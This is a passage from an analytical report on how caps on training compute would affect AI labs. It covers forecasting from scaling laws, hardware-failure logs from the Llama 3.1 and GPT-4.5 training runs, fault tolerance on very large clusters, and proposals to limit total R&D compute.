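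### Abilities are harder to predict than loss

Developers and regulators usually care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains part of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.35 but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.40. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. To forecast the score, engineers would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

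For about 90% of a set of science questions, the probability of the right answer rose closely with training compute (a correlation above 0.75). Considering only the listed answer options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the link with compute further.

Some trends reverse, so extrapolating from small models can give the wrong prediction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which only 39% of tasks improved predictably.

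Tests from 2025 are more encouraging, as long as the forecast doesn't extrapolate too far. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a model trained with 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP would solve school mathematics problems, using saved copies of smaller models from the same family. With one attempt or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had used at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it had to be about 1/30. If the 1/100 ratio held for modern models, a team under a 10^24 cap could make useful forecasts up to about 10^26 FLOP, and a team under a 10^22 cap up to about 10^24. But the models in this study were small and weak even for 2025, so the ratio may be different at the frontier.

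Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They fitted curves for 12 benchmarks to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested them on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was two percentage points, and the worst was 5.6 points, on school mathematics. That is accurate enough to be useful, but an engineer planning the first run after a long pause would probably want to extrapolate by more than a factor of 6.7.

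In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in two steps. They trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP each and fitted a curve from compute to loss on the exam. A second curve, from loss to exam score, also worked for models from other developers, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss when the questions were worded in the usual format, but 61% when the wording was modified. Engineers can use tiny models to learn how to design better tests of this kind. However, the fit also used a model with 8 billion parameters, so it did not depend on the small runs alone.

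### When small runs give the wrong answer

A forecast can also fail because a method that works well in small runs works badly in large ones. The best-known example is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others then at OpenAI concluded from small models that, as compute grew, developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. GPT-3, released that year, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model the researchers trained.

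Small runs alone could hardly have exposed the mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge in efficiency above it. Other researchers have traced the error to details such as which parameters Kaplan's team counted and how it set the learning rate at the start of training. A team under a compute cap might therefore avoid the same mistake by using better methods, but it would have no large run to reveal a new one.

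In a smaller case, Wortsman and colleagues found that a different way of scaling the attention scores, one part of the full method for transferring settings, slightly improved the loss of their smallest model but slightly worsened that of their largest.

More often, a small run identifies the right method but understates its value. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this reduction by comparing modern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. They define the gain from a new method as f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) FLOP to match what the old one achieves with C. A small run measures the gain correctly if f is the same at every scale, but understates the gain at large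 scale if f grows with C.

In their smallest runs, all the improvements they tested saved a factor of only 7.9 in compute. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and at a better level of loss it needed about a twenty-ninth of the compute of an LSTM. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they use for a notable model of 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
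|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could stop researchers from both discovering such methods and benefiting from them. The figures are very uncertain, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. They took their estimate of the benefit of mixture-of-experts models from other studies and did not test changes in training data.

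The 88% figure is less discouraging for a capped team than it sounds. The transformer already beat the LSTM in the small runs, so engineers would have chosen it even without knowing how good it would become. The smaller changes to transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every scale Gundlach's team tested, so a small run would have measured their benefit fairly well. Gundlach and colleagues also say some methods might lose in small runs and win in large ones, but they give no example.

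*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their main result but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. The paper illustrates the extreme case with a simple model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 instead brings capability to 10,000. If capability works this way, better algorithms don't help a team that has reached its compute limit. But if researchers expected a lasting cap, they might look for methods that work well in small runs, and estimates of the cap's effect based on the historical record would then be too high. After ten years, engineers might be very good at training small models with techniques that nobody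 would choose for a large one.

### What a capped team could check

Forecasting is a skill that improves with feedback, so it matters whether engineers can train the model they have made a forecast about. These are the runs that the main tests needed:

| Forecast | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Run predicted (FLOP) | Ratio | Lowest cap that allows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 10^26 |
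| GPT-4's coding score | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^26 |
| School mathematics, by Schaeffer and colleagues | 2 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 100 | 10^23 |
| Twelve benchmarks, by Krajewski and colleagues | 6 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^22 | 6.7 | 10^23 |

A team under a 10^24 FLOP cap could repeat the GPT-4 forecasting exercise on a smaller scale. It could fit a curve to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, write down its forecast and then train a model with 10^24, which is the same 10,000-fold jump that OpenAI made. The engineers would find out whether they had tuned their small models well enough and chosen the right curve. The exercise would still be possible under a 10^22 cap, but keeping the same ratio would limit the small runs to 10^18 FLOP, where models need far more careful tuning.

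The team could still make forecasts for runs above the cap, though it could not check them. To predict the loss at 10^26 FLOP from runs at 10^24, it would extrapolate by a factor of only 100, much less than OpenAI did. That might work well, but published forecasts are a biased sample, since companies have little reason to publicise the ones that failed.

Old runs would partly replace the missing check. Engineers could take a large model from before the cap, ignore its results and try to predict them from new small runs, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did with saved copies of existing models. This works only if the small runs use the same methods as the old model. They probably would under the approved-methods rule in MIRI's draft treaty. A cap without research restrictions would let methods keep changing, and within a few years engineers would be making forecasts about techniques that nobody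 had used in a large run.

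## Faults that grow with cluster size: Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5

Engineers can learn to forecast a model's loss or tune its learning rate on a few chips, but so few chips rarely fail, so they offer little practice in handling failures. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used up to 16,384 chips and stopped more than eight times a day. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 16 chips would run for about four months between stops. Logs like Meta's are the strongest evidence that some frontier engineering skills need very large clusters. Whether a low cap would keep engineers from practicing those skills depends on what it limits, because a cap on total compute does not limit the number of chips.

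### Llama 3.1's failure log

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^25 cap would have forbidden the run and a 10^26 cap would have allowed it. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers 54 days of pretraining with 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected:

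| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 | 35% |
| Chip's main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other parts of the chip | 42 | 10% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The first four rows are all chip faults, and together they make up 64% of the total. (Meta's report puts this at 58.7%, apparently because it misprints the share of the first row as 30.1%.)

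One broken chip can stop 16,000 because the chips exchange results at every training step before updating the model. If one stops responding, the others wait for it. Engineers or their software then have to find the fault, swap in a healthy server, reload a saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work.

Finding the fault can be difficult because a dead connection may produce no error message, and every chip waiting on it looks stuck too. Meta's software kept a running record of the exchanges between chips and saved it whenever an exchange took too long, which helped show where the fault began. Chips that still work but run slowly are harder to find, and one of them can hold back thousands of others. Meta's tools ranked the most suspicious exchanges, and checking the top few was usually enough to find the slow chips.

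The saved copies, called checkpoints, involve a trade-off. Frequent saving reduces the work lost in a failure, but each save may pause training. Suppose a save takes s minutes, the team saves every T minutes and a failure comes every M minutes. The average failure destroys T/2 minutes of work, so the fraction of time lost is roughly

s/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest when T = √(2sM), and it is then √(2s/M). Each of Meta's chips had to save up to 4 gigabytes, at most about 65 terabytes in all, which the storage system could write in about ten seconds at peak speed. With ten-second saves and a failure every 2.8 hours, the best interval is about seven and a half minutes, and the loss is 4.5%. If failures came every 27 minutes, the best interval would be three minutes and the loss 11%, not counting the time to restart.

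Meta kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time. Over the 54 days, only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. The skilled work was therefore mostly writing and improving that software, and an engineer who joined later could have watched hundreds of failures without repairing one. The run also gave little practice in stability control because, as with DeepSeek-V3, the loss stayed stable and nobody had to intervene to correct it.

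### From 16,000 chips to 100,000

If every chip causes interruptions at the same constant rate, the time between them on n chips is

M(n) = m / n

where m is the average working time per chip for each interruption. Llama 3.1's log gives m ≈ 16,384 × 2.78 hours ≈ 45,600 hours, or about five years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then stop every 27 minutes. Network links alone could cause that many stops. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate that if each link between a chip and its first switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would still lose one within half an hour.

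The proportional rule has some direct support. *CPR* (2020), a study of recommendation systems, found that the time between failures fell linearly as jobs used more machines. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) checked its projections against real jobs, but only those using up to about 4,000 chips.

The failure estimate for 100,000 chips depends heavily on which job's failure rate is used. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's figure for jobs on 1,024 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a South Korean training cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate for a later Meta job.

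| Job | Chips | Time between stops | Same rate on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 78 hours | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |

For training on 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues assume a fault every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the 32,000-chip job would suggest. Newer hardware or a network that spans several buildings might explain the difference. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) also cites a sevenfold variation in the fault rate over time within a single 16,000-chip cluster. So 27 minutes is a reasonable middle estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

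Engineers can get some of the same practice on smaller clusters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in after each failure and restarted from the latest checkpoint, much as a larger team would. Lablup hit a storage bottleneck on 60 servers that it had not seen in tests on two to four. Some faults of scale therefore begin at about 500 chips, far fewer than Meta's cluster had. Lablup also cites a study in which slow parts delayed 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips, by about a third on average.

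### GPT-4.5: more failures and a rare bug

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, calling it its "largest and best model for chat yet" (*Introducing GPT-4.5*, 2025). In a recorded talk that April, Sam Altman interviewed three of the people who built it. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but the speakers said that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase. Half a version therefore suggests about ten times GPT-4's compute. Using the earlier estimate for GPT-4, that is roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above every proposed cap except 10^27.

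No single cluster was large enough to train GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team had to use several and could not have reused GPT-4's software unchanged. *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the talk, also records that the old approach was "at the edge of what we could keep up with".

Failures became more frequent and more varied as the cluster grew, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the talk. They were most frequent early in the run, because the hardware was new and nobody yet understood its faults, and became much rarer later. OpenAI had planned for a year and done several large trial runs, but it still started the run with unresolved problems to avoid a long delay. At one point the forecast completion date was about two years away, but it moved closer as the engineers fixed problems.

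The best-known problem was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps. The team discussed and voted on possible causes, and the right one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in the summation function of PyTorch, the open-source software used in much AI training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* names the function as torch.sum. OpenAI mostly used its own code for such calculations and fell back on PyTorch in unusual cases, so the run reached PyTorch code that most users never run. Fixing the bug also solved several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

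Engineers might have missed this bug in a smaller run. If the chance of a crash was the same for every chip at every step, a job with a hundredth of the chips would have crashed once every 10,000 to 100,000 steps, and engineers would probably have blamed the hardware and restarted. Tootoonchian said the crash was easy to dismiss even at the larger run's higher rate.

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI. When Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with what the company now knew, Alex Paino, who led the pretraining work, guessed about five to ten people. His guess suggests that much of the skill in a frontier run ends up in software and written procedures, which might preserve it through a pause better than people's memories would. But those five to ten people would be using software from GPT-4.5, a much larger run than GPT-4.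 Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a team could not retrain GPT-4 to check that the software still worked.

### Work on clusters of 100,000 chips

Tootoonchian named fault tolerance first when asked what the next tenfold increase would need. On 100,000 chips, failures are more frequent and restarts are slower. Salpekar and colleagues found at Meta that connecting the chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Finding replacements could take another five minutes unless spares were ready, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. A full restart took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart left eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time, before subtracting the work lost since the last checkpoint.

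Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 chips, each with its own complete copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group drops out while the other 11 keep training. The repaired group copies the current state from a healthy one and adds nothing to the next update, so that every group finishes the step with the same parameters. The whole cluster now stands still for three minutes instead of ten, and for the other seven it works at 11/12 of full speed:

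(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

Meta briefly tested this method once at full scale. The test exposed two 45-second delays, one caused by a bug and the other by software that smooths the site's power use and reacts when all 98,000 chips stall together. Meta fixed the bug, found a way to prevent the other delay, and planned to repeat the test when it could get 100,000 chips again. So even one of the few companies with a cluster of this size had little time to run tests on it.

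The engineers did much of the preparation without it. They simulated the cluster on ordinary processors, skipping most of the arithmetic, and found that the procedure for agreeing which groups were healthy took nine seconds. They cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the procedure later took the same time on the real cluster. To test whether losing groups would harm the model, they trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens each, using 256 H100s. Each run took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below every cap discussed so far. They also deliberately caused about 1,500 faults in jobs on hundreds of chips, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Tests like these would be legal under any of the proposed caps, but they cover only faults that engineers have anticipated.

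Meta's clusters extend over several buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes new communication software that made a training job on 96,000 chips start as much as 11 times faster. The same software speeds up answers to users, so a company could keep improving parts of it without training anything.

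OpenAI and its partners have moved some fault recovery into the network itself, as Tootoonchian had wanted. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each chip's network card spreads its data over hundreds of paths. If data goes missing on one path, the card resends it on another and stops using the first within microseconds. A broken cable between a chip's network card and the nearest switch used to end the job, but now the chip loses an eighth of its bandwidth and keeps running. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that several links failed every minute during training without measurable harm, and that operators restarted four switches during a frontier run without having to coordinate with the training team.

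Araujo and colleagues wanted very small teams to be able to manage these networks. They published the specification for anyone to use, so a team returning to large-scale training after a pause could buy equipment that handles many of these faults. The team would need to remember less about handling faults, but would also get less practice at it while the equipment worked.

### The same compute on more chips

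A cap on total compute allows a cluster of any size if the run is short enough, so a team could legally use 100,000 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

With the proportional rule, a run's compute also determines how many failures to expect. The number is the run's chip-hours divided by m. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours, so the team can expect 694,000 / 45,600 ≈ 15 interruptions, whether it uses a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. (If the team put off planned maintenance, as it easily could in a short run, there would be about 14.) The number of chips determines how quickly the interruptions come, and so how much time restarts take up:

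| H100s | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time between failures | Time lost to ten-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 29 days | 46 hours | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 2.9 days | 4.6 hours | 4% |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 7 hours | 27 minutes | 37% |

A slow restart is a minor nuisance on a thousand chips, but on a hundred thousand it would stretch the seven-hour run to about 11 hours and bring the number of failures to about 24. Engineers have to develop something like Meta's 12 groups only for the largest cluster.

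Short runs on 100,000 chips would therefore give practice in launching a job, connecting the chips, recovering from common faults and managing power. The power consumption of Llama 3.1's cluster could change by tens of megawatts in an instant, and OpenAI starts its largest jobs slowly to avoid destabilising the grid. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million. A company that already used the chips to serve customers could perhaps afford a few such runs a year.

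Seven-hour runs would not reproduce weeks of continuous operation. With steps of 20 seconds, seven hours is about 1,250 steps, so a crash that occurs once in a thousand steps would probably appear once or not at all, and nobody would see a pattern. Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error, would turn up in only about one such run in five at Llama 3.1's rate. It is also one of the faults that most need skilled people. In Meta's later job on 32,000 chips, it and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced these to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a job that hung because two machines had defective cores. Software immediately narrowed the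 search to six machines, but finding the two took several days of testing.

A laboratory that did twelve such runs a year would have about 180 failures and perhaps two cases of silent corruption. But each run would start from scratch, so the engineers would never have to decide whether a model was still sound after two months of training. Slow problems, such as the data index that kept growing during SmolLM3's training, might never become visible.

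Under a cap of 10^23 FLOP, the largest legal run would last 42 minutes on 100,000 H100s, long enough for one or two failures. Under a cap of 10^22 FLOP, it would last four minutes, about as long as it takes to connect the chips.

### When a treaty limits FLOP/s

A cluster that can perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours can reach 10^26 in a month, so a violator's breakout time is short under a cap on total compute. A limit on speed lengthens the breakout time and also rules out short practice runs on very large clusters. The two proposed limits, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, allow about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They allow only about 4,400 and 44,000 of a later chip such as Nvidia's B200, which is a little over twice as fast, and fewer chips would probably mean fewer faults to practise on.

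Llama 3.1's cluster had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The stricter limit would have banned it, even though the same proposal would allow training runs 26 times as large as Llama 3.1's. The looser limit would allow even Meta's 98,000-chip test, which peaked at about 9.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Under a limit of 10^19, engineers could still work on one of Meta's groups of 8,192 chips. That is half the size of Llama 3.1's largest cluster, but the parallel training inside it may be much the same, since Llama 3.1's utilization was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Engineers could also divide a legal cluster into 12 small groups and practise losing and restoring them. They could not learn what happens when a fault stalls 98,000 chips at once. Meta discovered from such a stall that its power-smoothing software was slowing recovery.

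The treaty's definition of a cluster would matter too. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, so if the limit applied to each cluster separately, a company could comply and still train a model on far more chips than the limit. Limiting the total number of chips working on the same model would close that loophole.

If the compute cap applied only to training, engineers would still get some practice in fault recovery from serving models to customers. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in serving, notes that serving uses the same chips and connections as training and suffers the same hardware faults. But a fault during serving takes out one group of chips while the others keep answering users, so nobody has to restart the whole cluster.

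## How much of a laboratory's work stays below the cap

A company would do a seven-hour run on 100,000 chips only to give its engineers practice. Most research consists of experiments that a company would run anyway, and these are much smaller than the models they lead to. A cap on single runs leaves these experiments legal, however many there are. Their share of a laboratory's work depends on how the laboratory divides its compute, which companies rarely disclose.

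### Final runs and the rest of research

OpenAI in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI worked from press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute that year. OpenAI also spread the cost of its research compute over several years, at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, which makes the research compute $2 billion and total R&D compute spending $5 billion. It estimated that 9.6% of this went to final training runs, meaning those that directly produced a released or announced model (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

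Epoch AI's ranges for each model give a rough idea of how much of OpenAI's work a cap would have ruled out. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million, or 8% of OpenAI's R&D spending. GPT-4.5 was probably the only model in the estimate above 10^26 FLOP. A 10^25 cap would also have caught GPT-4o and perhaps the video model Sora Turbo, but all the final runs together made up only 9.6% of R&D spending. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore have ruled out final runs worth less than another 2% of that spending. The true loss would have been larger if some trial runs or unreleased models also exceeded the cap, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did.

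These are shares of spending, not of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs take 10% of the chip time at 40% utilization and everything else runs at 20%, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP. A cap would then remove nearly twice as large a share of the FLOP as of the chip time.

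Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At the middle of Denain and Wu's assumed price and utilization ranges, each company's released models together took about 10^25 FLOP to train. A 10^25 FLOP cap would therefore have left nearly all their work legal, though it would have stopped OpenAI's most important runs.

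Compute is also a poor guide to how people spend their time. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 8% of OpenAI's R&D spending by this estimate, but for a while it took almost all of the company's effort. A ban on that run would have removed far more practice, measured by tasks, than the compute share implies. Engineers could still have written the training software and tested it in smaller runs, but they would have lost the months of finding out why it failed on the full cluster.

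### Anthropic's figures for 2026

More recent disclosures do not separate final runs from experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report several measures, including how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's R&D compute during 13–20 July, and research driven by AI took about 12%. Both categories could include runs of any size, so neither figure can be used to work out how much a cap would forbid. A single week is also a short sample for a company whose large runs last for months.

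Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its IPO filing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. R&D compute therefore cost at least $4.45 billion in six months, more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI gives for the whole of 2025.

At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 3% of that minimum. Anthropic has not published any model's total training compute, but McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0, would have cost about 9% of the minimum. These percentages are rough because Anthropic uses a mixture of chips at prices it does not publish, but they suggest that no single model took up much of its research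 compute. The final runs could still add up to a large total if there were many.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, on OpenAI | 2024 | Spending on final runs of released or announced models | 9.6% of R&D compute |
| Denain and Wu, on MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | The same, for released models | 22.6% of R&D compute |
| Denain and Wu, on Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | The same, for released models | 12.3% of R&D compute |
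| Anthropic, in EconoTimes | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work; AI-driven research | 6%; 12% of R&D compute |
| Anthropic's filing, in Downing | January to June 2026 | Spending on R&D | Over half of all compute |

An outside review has not filled the gap. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

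### An invented laboratory

An example with invented numbers shows how little the height of the cap may matter, and when it matters a great deal. A laboratory uses 10^27 FLOP a year for research, with 30% going to two flagship runs of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP each and 70% to experiments.

If every experiment uses less than 10^24 FLOP, a cap of 10^26, 10^25 or 10^24 forbids the two flagship runs and nothing else. The compute share is 70% in each case. But suppose the experiments include ten trial runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a hundred of 2 × 10^24, each group taking 20% of the budget, and the remaining 30% goes to experiments below 10^24. The share then falls with the cap:

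| Cap (FLOP) | Still legal if all experiments are small | Still legal if experiments vary in size | Runs at the cap that the whole budget could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70% | 70% | 10 |
| 10^25 | 70% | 50% | 100 |
| 10^24 | 70% | 30% | 1,000 |

We cannot tell from the OpenAI estimate which column is closer to a real laboratory, because the estimate puts everything except the final runs in one category. To know the effect of a cap, a regulator would need a list of runs by size, which a company could produce from its own records.

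The last column matters after the cap takes effect. The laboratory still has its chips, so it can spend the 3 × 10^26 FLOP from the flagship runs on more experiments. Its budget would keep about 79,000 H100s busy all year, so under a 10^24 FLOP cap it could run 79 jobs at a time, each using 1,000 chips for 29 days. Its engineers would choose data mixtures, launch jobs and replace broken chips more often than before, but none of them would have managed a run like the flagship runs the laboratory used to depend on.

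### Limits on total research compute

A per-run cap leaves companies free to experiment below it, which is a weakness if the goal is to slow AI progress. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that most algorithmic progress comes from the roughly 90% of R&D compute used outside final training runs. Calero proposes a yearly cap on each company's total R&D compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches it. The proposal also caps individual runs, so that a company couldn't put its whole year's allowance into one model. Companies could earn a larger R&D allowance with an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that they can manage the risks. Calero does not suggest a height for either cap.

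The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities R&D, instead of the amount. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a hypothetical example in which a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, suggested a stricter version that would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

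Suppose the invented laboratory's research was all capabilities work and took up 64% of its compute. At the same utilization, the limits would have these effects:

| Rule | Research compute per year (FLOP) | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 cap on each run | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Capabilities work limited to 19% | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Limited to 15% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
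| Limited to 5% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

At 19%, the laboratory could keep one flagship run and would have about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP left for experiments, a fifth of what it used before. Its engineers would still get the hardest practice in parallel training, fault recovery and stability control, but much less practice in forecasting, architecture choice and data preparation, which depend on many small trials. A per-run cap has roughly the opposite effect. Calero's combination would reduce both kinds of practice, by amounts that depend on how high each cap is set.

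A limit on total research compute applies to small experiments because they are its main target. Larsen and Dean count experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and any use of AI models to support these toward the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Rehearsing a large launch could therefore use up part of the allowance even if it involved no new method. Calero would also count failed runs, so a team that had to restart training a model because of a bug, as the SmolLM3 team did, would have less compute left for the rest of the year.

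Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that gives an idea of the slowdown:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Cutting R&D compute from 64% to 19% multiplies progress by (19/64)^0.45, or about 0.58, if labour stays the same. Labour would probably fall too, because AI agents now do some of the research and their compute also counts. The formula is too simple for a per-run cap. It gives no slowdown if the company moves the freed compute into experiments, but some methods work only at scale. Calero gives the example of reasoning, which would hardly have worked in a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

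The unit of measurement affects which skills are worth keeping. Larsen and Dean count chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip. Under their limit, an engineer who raises utilization or gets 8-bit training to work lets the laboratory do more research with the same allowance, so the techniques that DeepSeek developed would stay valuable. Calero counts FLOP, partly because chip-hours would affect companies unevenly. Under a FLOP limit, as under a per-run cap, those techniques would allow no extra research.

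A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work also allows more of that work as a company buys chips. If a company cut that share from 64% to 19%, and its compute grew at the rate that *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives for spending, it would be using as much compute for capabilities as before the cut in about ten and a half months.

Both proposals are harder to check than a cap on large runs, because the work is spread over thousands of jobs. Calero warns that a company might relabel research as customer service or split itself into several firms. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job and outside auditors to verify the totals. The version on the proposal's website suggests a public report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not classed as capabilities work.

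Some practice could move into the protected categories. Safety researchers also train models, and a company that serves more customers needs more people who can keep large clusters running. But the August proposal would make companies publish the code behind their required safety work, and the AI Futures Project admits that companies might then avoid using their best training software for it. In that case, engineers on those projects would practise only with software the company was willing to publish.

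### Models that know how to train models

People no longer do all of the engineering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding tool in February 2025. At such a company, people can lose a skill even without a cap, while the company's ability to do the work stays the same or grows.

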